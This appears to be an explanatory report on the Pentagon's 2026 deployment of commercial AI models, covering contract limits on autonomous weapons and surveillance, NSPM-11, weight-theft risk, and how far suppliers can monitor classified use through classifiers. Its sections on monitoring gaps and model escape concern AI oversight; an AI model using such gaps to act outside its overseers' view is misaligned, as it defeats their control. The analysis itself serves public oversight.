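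Updates have to take the same route. OpenAI can change the public ChatGPT whenever it likes, but a model on a separated network stays as it is until somebody transfers a new version and the responsible officials accept it. Updates to the classifiers, small programs that screen requests and answers, must go through the same process, and OpenAI plans to keep updating them. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael argued the lead among AI companies changes every month, perhaps every week. If he is right, any version on a classified network risks falling behind soon after its approval. But a version that doesn't change is easier to test, and a unit that has learned its weaknesses can plan around them.

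### Cloud deployment and devices in the field

OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud. It does not put them on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those inside a drone or vehicle) because models running there could be used in autonomous weapons.

A drone that must keep working when its radio link fails has to carry its own model, small enough for the drone's chips and battery. Nobody can correct or replace that model during the flight. In a data centre, filters can run beside a much larger model, and the operator can switch the model off or replace it for all users at once. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power. This promise therefore restricts OpenAI less than it would restrict a maker of small models.

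A model running in a data centre can still be used with weapons, by suggesting targets to an officer or sending instructions over a link to a machine. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", which did not require a model on board a weapon. The Intercept also cites a New York Times report of August 2026 on fully autonomous drones whose machine learning software runs on Nvidia chips, so at least one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers has technology in the field.

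xAI has not drawn the same line. In December 2025 xAI wrote that its tools would reach staff "from the Pentagon to the tactical edge", which is military language for units near the fighting. That might mean models on local devices, or just soldiers with a connection to a distant server.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the most widely used of these deployments, is an unclassified Pentagon website where military staff, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for controlled information up to level 5. The Pentagon opened it on 9 December 2025 with only Gemini for Government, according to its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).

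The launch was hasty. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing DefenseScoop, reports that a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on people's screens without warning, and that at least one senior Army official and the people in that official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Hegseth cleared up the confusion with a memo telling everyone in the department to log in and use AI every day.

The Pentagon had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon after Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the dispute with Anthropic derailed the plan for Claude. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on the same day, more than eight months after Gemini.

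| Date | Models available | People who had used the site |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Gemini | launch day |
| February 2026 | Gemini | over 1 million |
| 1 May 2026 | Gemini | over 1.3 million |
| 31 August 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | over 1.7 million |

The department has a little over 3 million people, so more than half had tried the site by the end of August. Most of the growth came at the start. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports a million users in the first two months, and the site added roughly 100,000 a month after that. These are counts of unique users, so somebody who logged in once because of Hegseth's memo counts as much as somebody who uses Gemini all day.

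The number of prompts is a better measure of regular use. In her July letter, Warren quoted the Pentagon's figure of "tens of millions" in the first five months. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the average is about 15 to 76 prompts per user over the five months, or 3 to 15 a month. This is modest for a tool that Hegseth wanted in daily use. Use was probably uneven, with a small group of heavy users and a large group who hardly came back.

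Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent differed in their enthusiasm. One no longer accepts work that staff haven't run through AI at least once. Another said they got as much done in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. That official blamed the platform, which could not connect to other software or an email inbox and did not let them build agents. The Pentagon, however, says that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May. Both statements can be true if access to the agent tools varies, or if the Pentagon counts very simple agents.

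Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The work they describe is mostly paperwork: travel forms, contracts, supply updates, transport requests and planning documents. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, routine work like this.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

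The Pentagon made separate agreements for classified work. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight suppliers for the Pentagon's networks at impact levels 6 and 7. The stated purposes are to combine data, improve situational understanding and support decisions, but it was not clear how the Pentagon would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

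Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX provide frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide data centres. Google also runs its own cloud. Nvidia, best known for its chips, agreed to provide its Nemotron models for use in agents. Because these models are open, the Pentagon can inspect and modify them without asking Nvidia, which removes most of the Pentagon's dependence on Nvidia and most of Nvidia's control over the models.

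Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, also intends to build open models, but it had not released one when the Pentagon announced the agreement, so the agreement could not mean that a publicly available model was about to go onto a classified network. TechSpot reports that the company's spokeswoman called the agreement a "shared understanding" and a first step. Warren asked Hegseth why the department had chosen the company and by what criteria. For the other companies, too, hosting, approval and transfer come after signing.

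### Moving classified work off Claude

The Pentagon needed these alternatives because it had barred Claude as a supply chain risk after the dispute over permitted uses. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a transition to end by September.

Switching models takes time because software built around one model does not automatically work well with another. Two models can give different answers to the same instructions, format them differently, or fail on different tasks. The replacement first needs its own approval and its own copy on the same network. Engineers then have to rewrite the instructions, reconnect the tools that the model operates, and repeat the tests on real work. By then, Claude was part of systems that the military and its contractors had built, so the Pentagon could not do all of this itself.

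On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said everything on Maven and Palantir's other systems had switched months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. A platform such as Maven is probably easier to convert than a collection of separate programs, because Palantir can replace the model behind it once for many users. The remaining 10% may therefore have been disproportionately hard to move. It is also unclear whether Michael was counting systems, users or requests.

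Michael said that users on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. This is weak evidence about quality, because he had led the department through the break with Anthropic and had a strong reason to call the change a success. The official who worked much faster with Claude at home was comparing a private computer with a restricted government website, so that experience is not good evidence that Claude is better. A fair comparison would give the models the same classified tasks on the same platform.

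Michael described the Pentagon as "solely reliant" on one model and concluded that it never should have been. But OpenAI's models had been approved in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds since early 2025, so an alternative existed, at least on paper. The dependence came from how contractors and military users had built their systems. Agreements with eight companies will not prevent the same dependence from recurring if each important system still works with only one of their models.

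### Copies of the weights and the risk of theft

Every classified network that runs a frontier model needs at least one copy of the weights. A thief who obtains any copy can run the model without the company's filters and train away its remaining refusals. More copies give thieves more places to attack, and involve more administrators, technicians and transfers, any of which could expose the weights.

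Each government copy of a model adds to the total risk of theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a theft is 5% a year from the company's own data centres and 1% a year from each well-protected government copy, and that thefts are independent of each other. One government copy raises the total risk from 5% to 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6%. Six copies, for example at three hosts with a Secret and a Top Secret cloud each, roughly double the risk to 1 − (0.95 × 0.99⁶), or about 10.6%.

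The government copies may be much harder to steal than this assumes. They sit on networks without an internet connection, in buildings that only people with clearances may enter, and the file is so large that it is difficult to carry out unnoticed. A company's researchers, by contrast, need regular access to the weights. If the government runs the same model as the public, a sensible thief would probably target the commercial copy. In that case, better security at the company would reduce the risk of theft far more than keeping the model off classified networks.

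A government version that refuses less and knows more about defence is worth more to a foreign military than the public model. If it was trained on secret documents, its weights may also reveal some of their contents. Classified networks are constant targets for the most capable foreign intelligence services, which may already have people inside. Separation from the internet offers little protection against a technician with legitimate access.

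Government work could also make the company's own copies safer. When the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break into an environment or a model could escape from it, it may find faults that also exist in the commercial service, and the company can then repair both. The benefit depends on whether the agency is allowed to share its findings and whether the two systems have enough software in common. This matters little for Nvidia's Nemotron, because Nvidia already gives the weights away and only the Pentagon's own modifications would be worth stealing.

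## Contract terms on permitted uses

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Officials and contracts also use the phrase "all lawful purposes", which means the same thing. The alternative is a contract that excludes specific uses even where they are legal. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors.

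The Pentagon denies doing either. In a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. If so, Anthropic's exclusions would have had little effect on the Pentagon's work at the time. The dispute was mainly about who has the authority to set limits.

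### The case for all lawful purposes

Americans elect the president and Congress, who decide when the country uses force and under which rules. Officers answer to them through the chain of command, and a court can punish an officer who breaks the law. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Though AI executives are unelected, there are so few frontier companies that any limits they all adopted would work almost like a law.

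Some critics of the industry share part of this concern. Khlaaf, who doubts that the companies should forecast their own risks, also told The Intercept that it is worrying to give private corporations power over decisions in warfare that ultimately belong to the state, including what guardrails apply to its military use of AI.

A further, practical argument against named exclusions is that they rely on vague words. Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The supplier might consider a missile defence system that has to react within seconds to be an autonomous weapon when the Pentagon does not. A commander cannot wait for lawyers to settle the disagreement, and a supplier sure of its own reading might withdraw the service mid-operation.

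The democratic argument shows that elected institutions should control the military, but it does not follow that a company must sell its product for every legal use. Companies often turn down legal business, and the Pentagon can buy from other suppliers. The argument was therefore strongest while the Pentagon depended on Claude for much of its classified work, and it has weakened with each additional supplier.

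### The case for named exclusions

A promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon itself can rewrite. In domestic surveillance, the best-known gap concerns data that companies collect through phone apps and websites and then sell. Agencies have bought this data without a warrant, reasoning that they don't need one for something anyone can buy. Until recently, turning millions of these records into profiles of individuals took many analysts, which gave people some protection. AI removes much of that labor without any change in the law.

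Who interprets the law also matters. In classified work the executive branch usually does, and few disputes reach a court. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former official of the National Security Agency (NSA), would have Congress set the limits, rather than the lab, the executive or the courts. Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy under Biden, doubts in the same piece that the Trump administration accepts limits on executive power.

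The other main argument is that current models are too unreliable. A legal weapon can still fail in untested conditions, and the company that trained a model may know its weaknesses best. Early in the Iran war, the US struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The reported fault lay in the data and people were still in charge, so the case is not good evidence against the models. But with a fully autonomous system, there would have been one fewer chance to catch the mistake.

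Better models weaken the case against autonomous weapons, at least as far as it depends on models being unreliable, but they strengthen the case against mass surveillance because they make surveillance more effective.

### OpenAI's clauses on weapons and automated decisions

OpenAI published part of its agreement on 28 February 2026 and added new clauses on 2 March. It has not released the full contract. The company also announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Unlike the red lines, most of the published clauses have exceptions.

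The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. These conditions add little to the limits already in law, because the Pentagon decides what its operations require and writes many of the protocols.

The next clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore excludes only uses for which another rule already requires human control. The most important of these rules is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023,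 Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires human judgment, while OpenAI's clause applies only where human control is required. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that judgment and control are different, so the directive never triggers the clause. If they mean the same thing, the clause forbids what the directive already forbids. An outsider normally can't enforce an internal Pentagon policy, but under the clause OpenAI could treat a violation as a breach of contract and terminate the agreement.

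The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same authorities. A further sentence also repeats existing policy. It cites Directive 3000.09 and requires rigorous verification, validation and testing before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems.

### OpenAI's clauses on surveillance

The February text on intelligence also consists largely of existing law. The Pentagon must handle private information in line with two intelligence statutes, the main presidential order on intelligence, directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents). This excludes little, because almost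 any programme has some constraint. The text also bars use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws.

The March additions are much stronger. They bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The ban explicitly covers deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI thus obtained a protection that existing law does not clearly provide, and closed much of the gap that critics worry about most. Because the clause isn't limited to *mass* surveillance, it should also protect a single person.

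The terms still have three weaknesses. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that turns up while analysts are studying foreigners. The ban does not cover foreign students and most temporary workers, because they are not US persons. The main sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might only give the reason for the ban but could also limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. The second reading is probably wrong, because it would make the reference to bought data nearly pointless, but explicit wording could have ruled it out.

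OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. This restriction goes well beyond existing law, which does not stop the NSA from using ChatGPT. But OpenAI describes it as an assurance and does not include it in the contract clauses it quotes. The two sides can also lift it by signing a new agreement. It is unclear whether the restriction covers intelligence staff inside ordinary military commands. It also does not obviously affect OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, which intelligence agencies could use before this agreement.

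The Intercept concluded that the agreement ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. That conclusion fits the February clauses well but is too harsh for the March ones, unless the Pentagon adopts the narrow reading of "consistent with applicable laws".

### Are the rules fixed as they stood at signing?

If a contract clause depends on Pentagon policy, what it permits can change when the policy changes. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models.

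The published text of OpenAI's contract freezes at most one rule as it stood on a particular date. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the date appears in the sentence about testing. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons has no date and refers only to what law, regulation or policy "requires". The surveillance clauses give the years of two statutes, 1947 and 1978, but only to identify the acts, both of which Congress has amended many times. "Applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when somebody uses the system. Lawyers who want to freeze a rule usually write that it applies as in effect on a certain date. OpenAI's contract may include such wording in a part that the company has not released.

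Two changes since February show why this matters. In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, the new version describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". This language does not repeal a current duty, so it may not alter OpenAI's position yet. In June, President Trump rescinded a Biden memorandum on AI in national security. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that the memorandum's accompanying framework had banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for others. If OpenAI is right, those bans should still apply to its models, provided the contract refers to them, but the published clauses do not mention them by name.

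Even a complete freeze would not secure OpenAI's red line on weapons, because the directive it would preserve prohibits no particular weapon. The Pentagon can also waive parts of that directive. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires it to give notice of such waivers.

### The terms for Google, xAI and Anthropic

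OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, but Google's terms appear to be looser than OpenAI's. Google amended its contract in late April 2026 to put Gemini on classified networks, and a source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use" (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). The full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so outsiders know the terms only from passages The Information obtained.

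eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reproduces the main passage of Google's agreement with the Pentagon, in which the parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI's contract states its restrictions with "will not" and "shall not", whereas "should not" usually expresses a recommendation, which a court might not treat as a duty. The words about human oversight could also be read to permit even mass surveillance as long as a human supervises it.

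Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The wording does cover target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses leave out.

Google can still refuse a project before it starts. Tom's Hardware reports that in February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The ability to refuse probably gives Google more influence than the clause does, but only over work that needs its active help, not over uses of a general model that the Pentagon already has on its network.

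Even less is known about xAI's terms. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose". Neither the text of xAI's classified agreement nor any list of exclusions is public, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the agreement.

Anthropic's proposed wording isn't public either, but its two exclusions are. Accounts differ slightly on how the disagreement arose. Nguyen writes that Anthropic refused to drop two existing limits, while The Intercept describes a follow-up deal that Anthropic would not sign without them. Both accounts can be true if the limits came from Anthropic's earlier terms and the Pentagon left them out of the new ones. Either way, Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the use was legal. OpenAI clearly obtained such a prohibition only for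 domestic surveillance, if at all.

| Company | Text available | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excerpts published by the company | Excluded where existing rules require human control | Deliberate surveillance of US persons excluded, including with bought data | OpenAI claims full discretion |
| Google | Passages in press reports | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance, perhaps with the same exception | Google adjusts them on request |
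| xAI | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic (not agreed) | None | Fully autonomous weapons excluded | Mass surveillance excluded | Unknown |

### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July, OpenAI published principles for national security and law enforcement work, which also apply to its existing Pentagon agreement. The company said the three contractual restrictions it had announced in February were consistent with these principles.

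The principles restrict surveillance more broadly than the contract in some ways. They protect anyone within a government's jurisdiction, including people who are not US persons. They rule out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and use these against them. But the general ban covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so a large surveillance programme that Congress had authorised, with some limits, could fall outside this ban.

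The principles on weapons are looser than the February red line. OpenAI now requires "appropriate human judgment", which it says does not mean a human decision on every action. People must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the duration and the area. For example, an officer might tell a group of drones to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley for the next hour, and the drones would then find and strike individual vehicles without asking again. The principles seem to allow this if the officer understood the system and set its limits properly, though OpenAI would review it closely. Most people would call these drones autonomous weapons, which OpenAI had said its technology would not direct.

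The wording that bars the military from using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons comes from the February restrictions, which OpenAI repeated in its announcement of the July principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mistakenly attributed it to the principles themselves in late November.

OpenAI's position has some logic, because a defence against incoming missiles may leave no time for individual approvals, and a person who approves an action every two seconds isn't exercising much judgment. The principles explicitly cover whether reviewers have the time and understanding to intervene. They are also closer to the Pentagon's own policy than the red line was, so they give OpenAI less reason to refuse something the Pentagon wants.

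Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce its principles, and the company can revise them. It expects its decisions to form a kind of "case law", but commits only to sharing these precedents internally, as far as legal and security obligations allow. It looks to public institutions for outside checks, supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and in August launched a programme to help oversight bodies understand AI (OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026)).

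### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

While the companies were refining their limits, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, making the government's own position policy. It replaced the Biden memorandum and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon.

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade the system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Section 2(d) limits use to what is lawful, as the Pentagon wanted. It prohibits unlawful or unauthorised surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties.

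Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. They may terminate for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors, so a model supplier can't avoid it by selling through Palantir or Amazon. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence, and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

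The law firm Crowell & Moring reads section 3(b) as an order to terminate contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026)). That was probably the intention, given the dispute with Anthropic, but the text is narrower. Section 2 does not contain the phrase "all lawful purposes", negotiating an exclusion does not give a company the ability to switch anything off, and a single refusal is not a repeated pattern. An agency could arguably sign a contract that excludes domestic surveillance, provided the supplier has no technical means of enforcing the exclusion during a mission. Few officials are likely to try this, and the memorandum gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

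EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the memorandum lacks the earlier framework's list of prohibited uses and refers to the civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens have constitutional rights too. Horowitz sees more continuity than change on policy and welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, but questions whether people will trust this White House to apply it. The loss of the list matters most for contracts that allow all lawful purposes, because they automatically permit more when the government drops a prohibition.

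### Can a company run its own safety system under section 2(c)?

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around the model, and that it runs and updates the classifiers itself. A classifier prevents a use of the system when it blocks a request, and an update that blocks more requests could degrade the system. If OpenAI can install such an update on its own, it has the kind of capability that section 2(c) tells agencies to eliminate. A promise not to abuse that capability might satisfy the words "contractual clauses", but the section is about what a company is able to do.

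OpenAI's control over its safeguards is compatible with section 2(c) if the government approves each version before it goes into use. On a classified network this may happen anyway, because officials have to accept updates before staff install them. OpenAI would then decide which safeguards to offer, and the Pentagon would know what they block when it accepts them. The memorandum also requires systems that people can monitor and correct, which classifiers can help with. A classifier that only records suspicious requests, without blocking them, would be even easier to reconcile with section 2(c).

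But such an arrangement gives OpenAI much less discretion than it appears to. The Pentagon could refuse a stricter filter and keep using the old version. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon had broken its terms, but a sudden withdrawal would also cut people off from a system they depend on. The contract would probably need a transition period, during which the disputed use might continue. Google's agreement to adjust its filters on request does not create this conflict.

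OpenAI and the Pentagon haven't publicly explained how they reconcile their agreement with section 2(c). OpenAI's July announcement repeats its three restrictions without mentioning control of the safety stack. Its principles list classifiers, audit logs and other tools as possible additions to government oversight where the risk warrants them, a more modest role than OpenAI described in February.

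### The update to the autonomous weapons directive

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no revised directive had appeared in public by early December, and the 2023 version was still the latest available.

The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April, although it cleared the 2023 directive for public release. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules on AI could be secret in any case. Outsiders already know little about how the directive works in practice, because the Pentagon does not comment on its reviews of particular weapons, as a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023).

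The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered officials to create a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The office in charge will recommend investments and design a faster way to buy autonomous systems.

How a new directive defines a weapon matters a great deal to the AI companies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. OpenAI's assurance on autonomous weapons relies heavily on its models running in the cloud rather than on the weapon itself. Under the CSIS definition, a model in a data centre could be part of an autonomous weapon, so that assurance would no longer be enough.

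Congress could settle some of this by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, which Liang describes, would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how it selected targets. It would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

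## What a supplier can see of classified use

A company that prohibits a use needs a way to detect violations by customers. It can monitor requests to its public service because it runs the computers that answer them. On a classified network, a cloud provider runs the computers, and most of the evidence the company would normally collect stays on that network.

### Enforcement on a public service

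When someone sends a request to Claude or ChatGPT over the internet, the company can log it with the account it came from. Some classifiers block an answer immediately, and others flag the account so staff can read the conversation and ban the user.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that the company's models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. Anthropic therefore concluded that it needed safeguards on its own platform, including a new classifier, against people who use Claude for surveillance or weapons development.

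### What remained for Claude on classified networks

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon produced the most detailed public account of how many of commercial Claude's protections still apply on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections on the commercial version: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy.

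Of the supplier's safeguards, training carries over best to classified use because its effects are in the model's weights. Monitoring is much more limited. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy still applies, but the court called it "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

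Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is in place. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before they accept it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance throughout, but the clearance alone did not let it see how the Pentagon used Claude.

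Anthropic had a motive to stress all this, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage the model. But the Pentagon had the opposite motive and produced no contrary evidence. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter deployed models, though an audit was under way. The evidence that Anthropic could not interfere is therefore good. Its lack of control also meant that it had to take the Pentagon's word that the two exclusions were being respected.

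### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI says its arrangement is stronger. It expects to use classifiers it runs to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and it has safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". By contrast, it says, other labs reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

That fairly describes much of Anthropic's arrangement. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. He wrote it on the day of OpenAI's deal, so he may have known little about the terms.

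| Safeguard | Public services | Claude Gov | OpenAI on classified networks, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Yes, but it refuses less on classified material | Yes |
| Classifiers | Detect misuse and sometimes block it | Record risk scores but cannot block | OpenAI runs and updates them; it has not said whether they block |
| Company can read prompts | Yes | No | Not stated |
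| Company can stop the use | It can ban accounts | It cannot shut down the model | It can terminate the contract |

Cloud hosting makes these classifiers possible, but someone at OpenAI still has to receive their results. If a flagged prompt contains secret information, only people with the right clearance and a need to see that material may read it. OpenAI has not explained who receives the flags or how much of the conversation they can see.

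Even a reviewer who could see every request and answer would not always know their purpose. A request to match a phone's movements to a list of addresses looks much the same whether the phone belongs to a foreign spy or an American voter. If a request asks the model to mark vehicles in a photograph, the reviewer can't tell from it whether an officer will check the result before anyone fires. Platforms such as Maven make the purpose harder to determine, because they may send the model only a small part of a larger task.

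The volume of requests also makes violations hard to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network handles a million prompts a month and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 flags, of which nine are real. Staff would have to read roughly 1,100 flagged prompts to find each violation. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more violations.

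OpenAI's engineers may learn more about classified use than its classifiers can detect. The February amendment allows them to work in places including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer who helps a unit build a tool usually learns what it is for, but sees only that unit's work and cannot share classified details with colleagues who lack clearances.

### The redacted "System Oversight" section

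The contract text that might answer some of these questions is secret. The Intercept received the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment with every word blacked out. The section might cover OpenAI's access to logs, the approval of new classifiers, or what happens after a suspected violation. It might equally describe how the Pentagon oversees the system, with no role for OpenAI.

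The section's existence shows that the parties put something about oversight in writing, which slightly supports OpenAI's public account, but it does not establish that OpenAI can verify anything independently.

The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but without those companies' agreements for classified networks the comparison says almost nothing.

### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

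Most of what outsiders know about operational use comes from journalists with anonymous sources. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report makes some use of Claude plausible, but it does not establish what the model did or whether it made any difference.

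The evidence on Iran is somewhat stronger because both the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude for targeting. The Journal's phrase, "target identification", covers work ranging from searching intelligence reports for the location of a known building to proposing new targets from imagery.

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March during the war, Anthropic wrote that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using Claude in its most important missions. Its lawyers may have chosen the word to avoid confirming a secret. Anthropic may also have had no better source than the newspapers, because it cannot read the prompts.

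On 28 February, the first day of the war, the US struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. The court record makes his answer believable. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* cites a Bloomberg report that both outdated data and too much reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. Claude was available in Maven, but Maven combines many data sources and programs, so Claude's availability does not show that it picked out the school. In November the Pentagon still declined to discuss the strike because of a continuing investigation.

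### The Vals study of public models

Since safety training is the layer that survives best on a classified network, it matters how well it works. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models and counts parts of the US government among its customers, tested this on public models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared on 17 November and describes three experiments:

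- **Drone images.** The researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics, and saved almost 200 camera views. The models marked targets in images from attack, bomber and observer drones.
- **Battlefield survey.** The models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. After a positive report came a simulated strike, and the model then saw an image of the result.
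- **Satellite images.** The models marked military targets in real images of the area around the Minab school, which stands beside a military compound. Each model did this 32 times.

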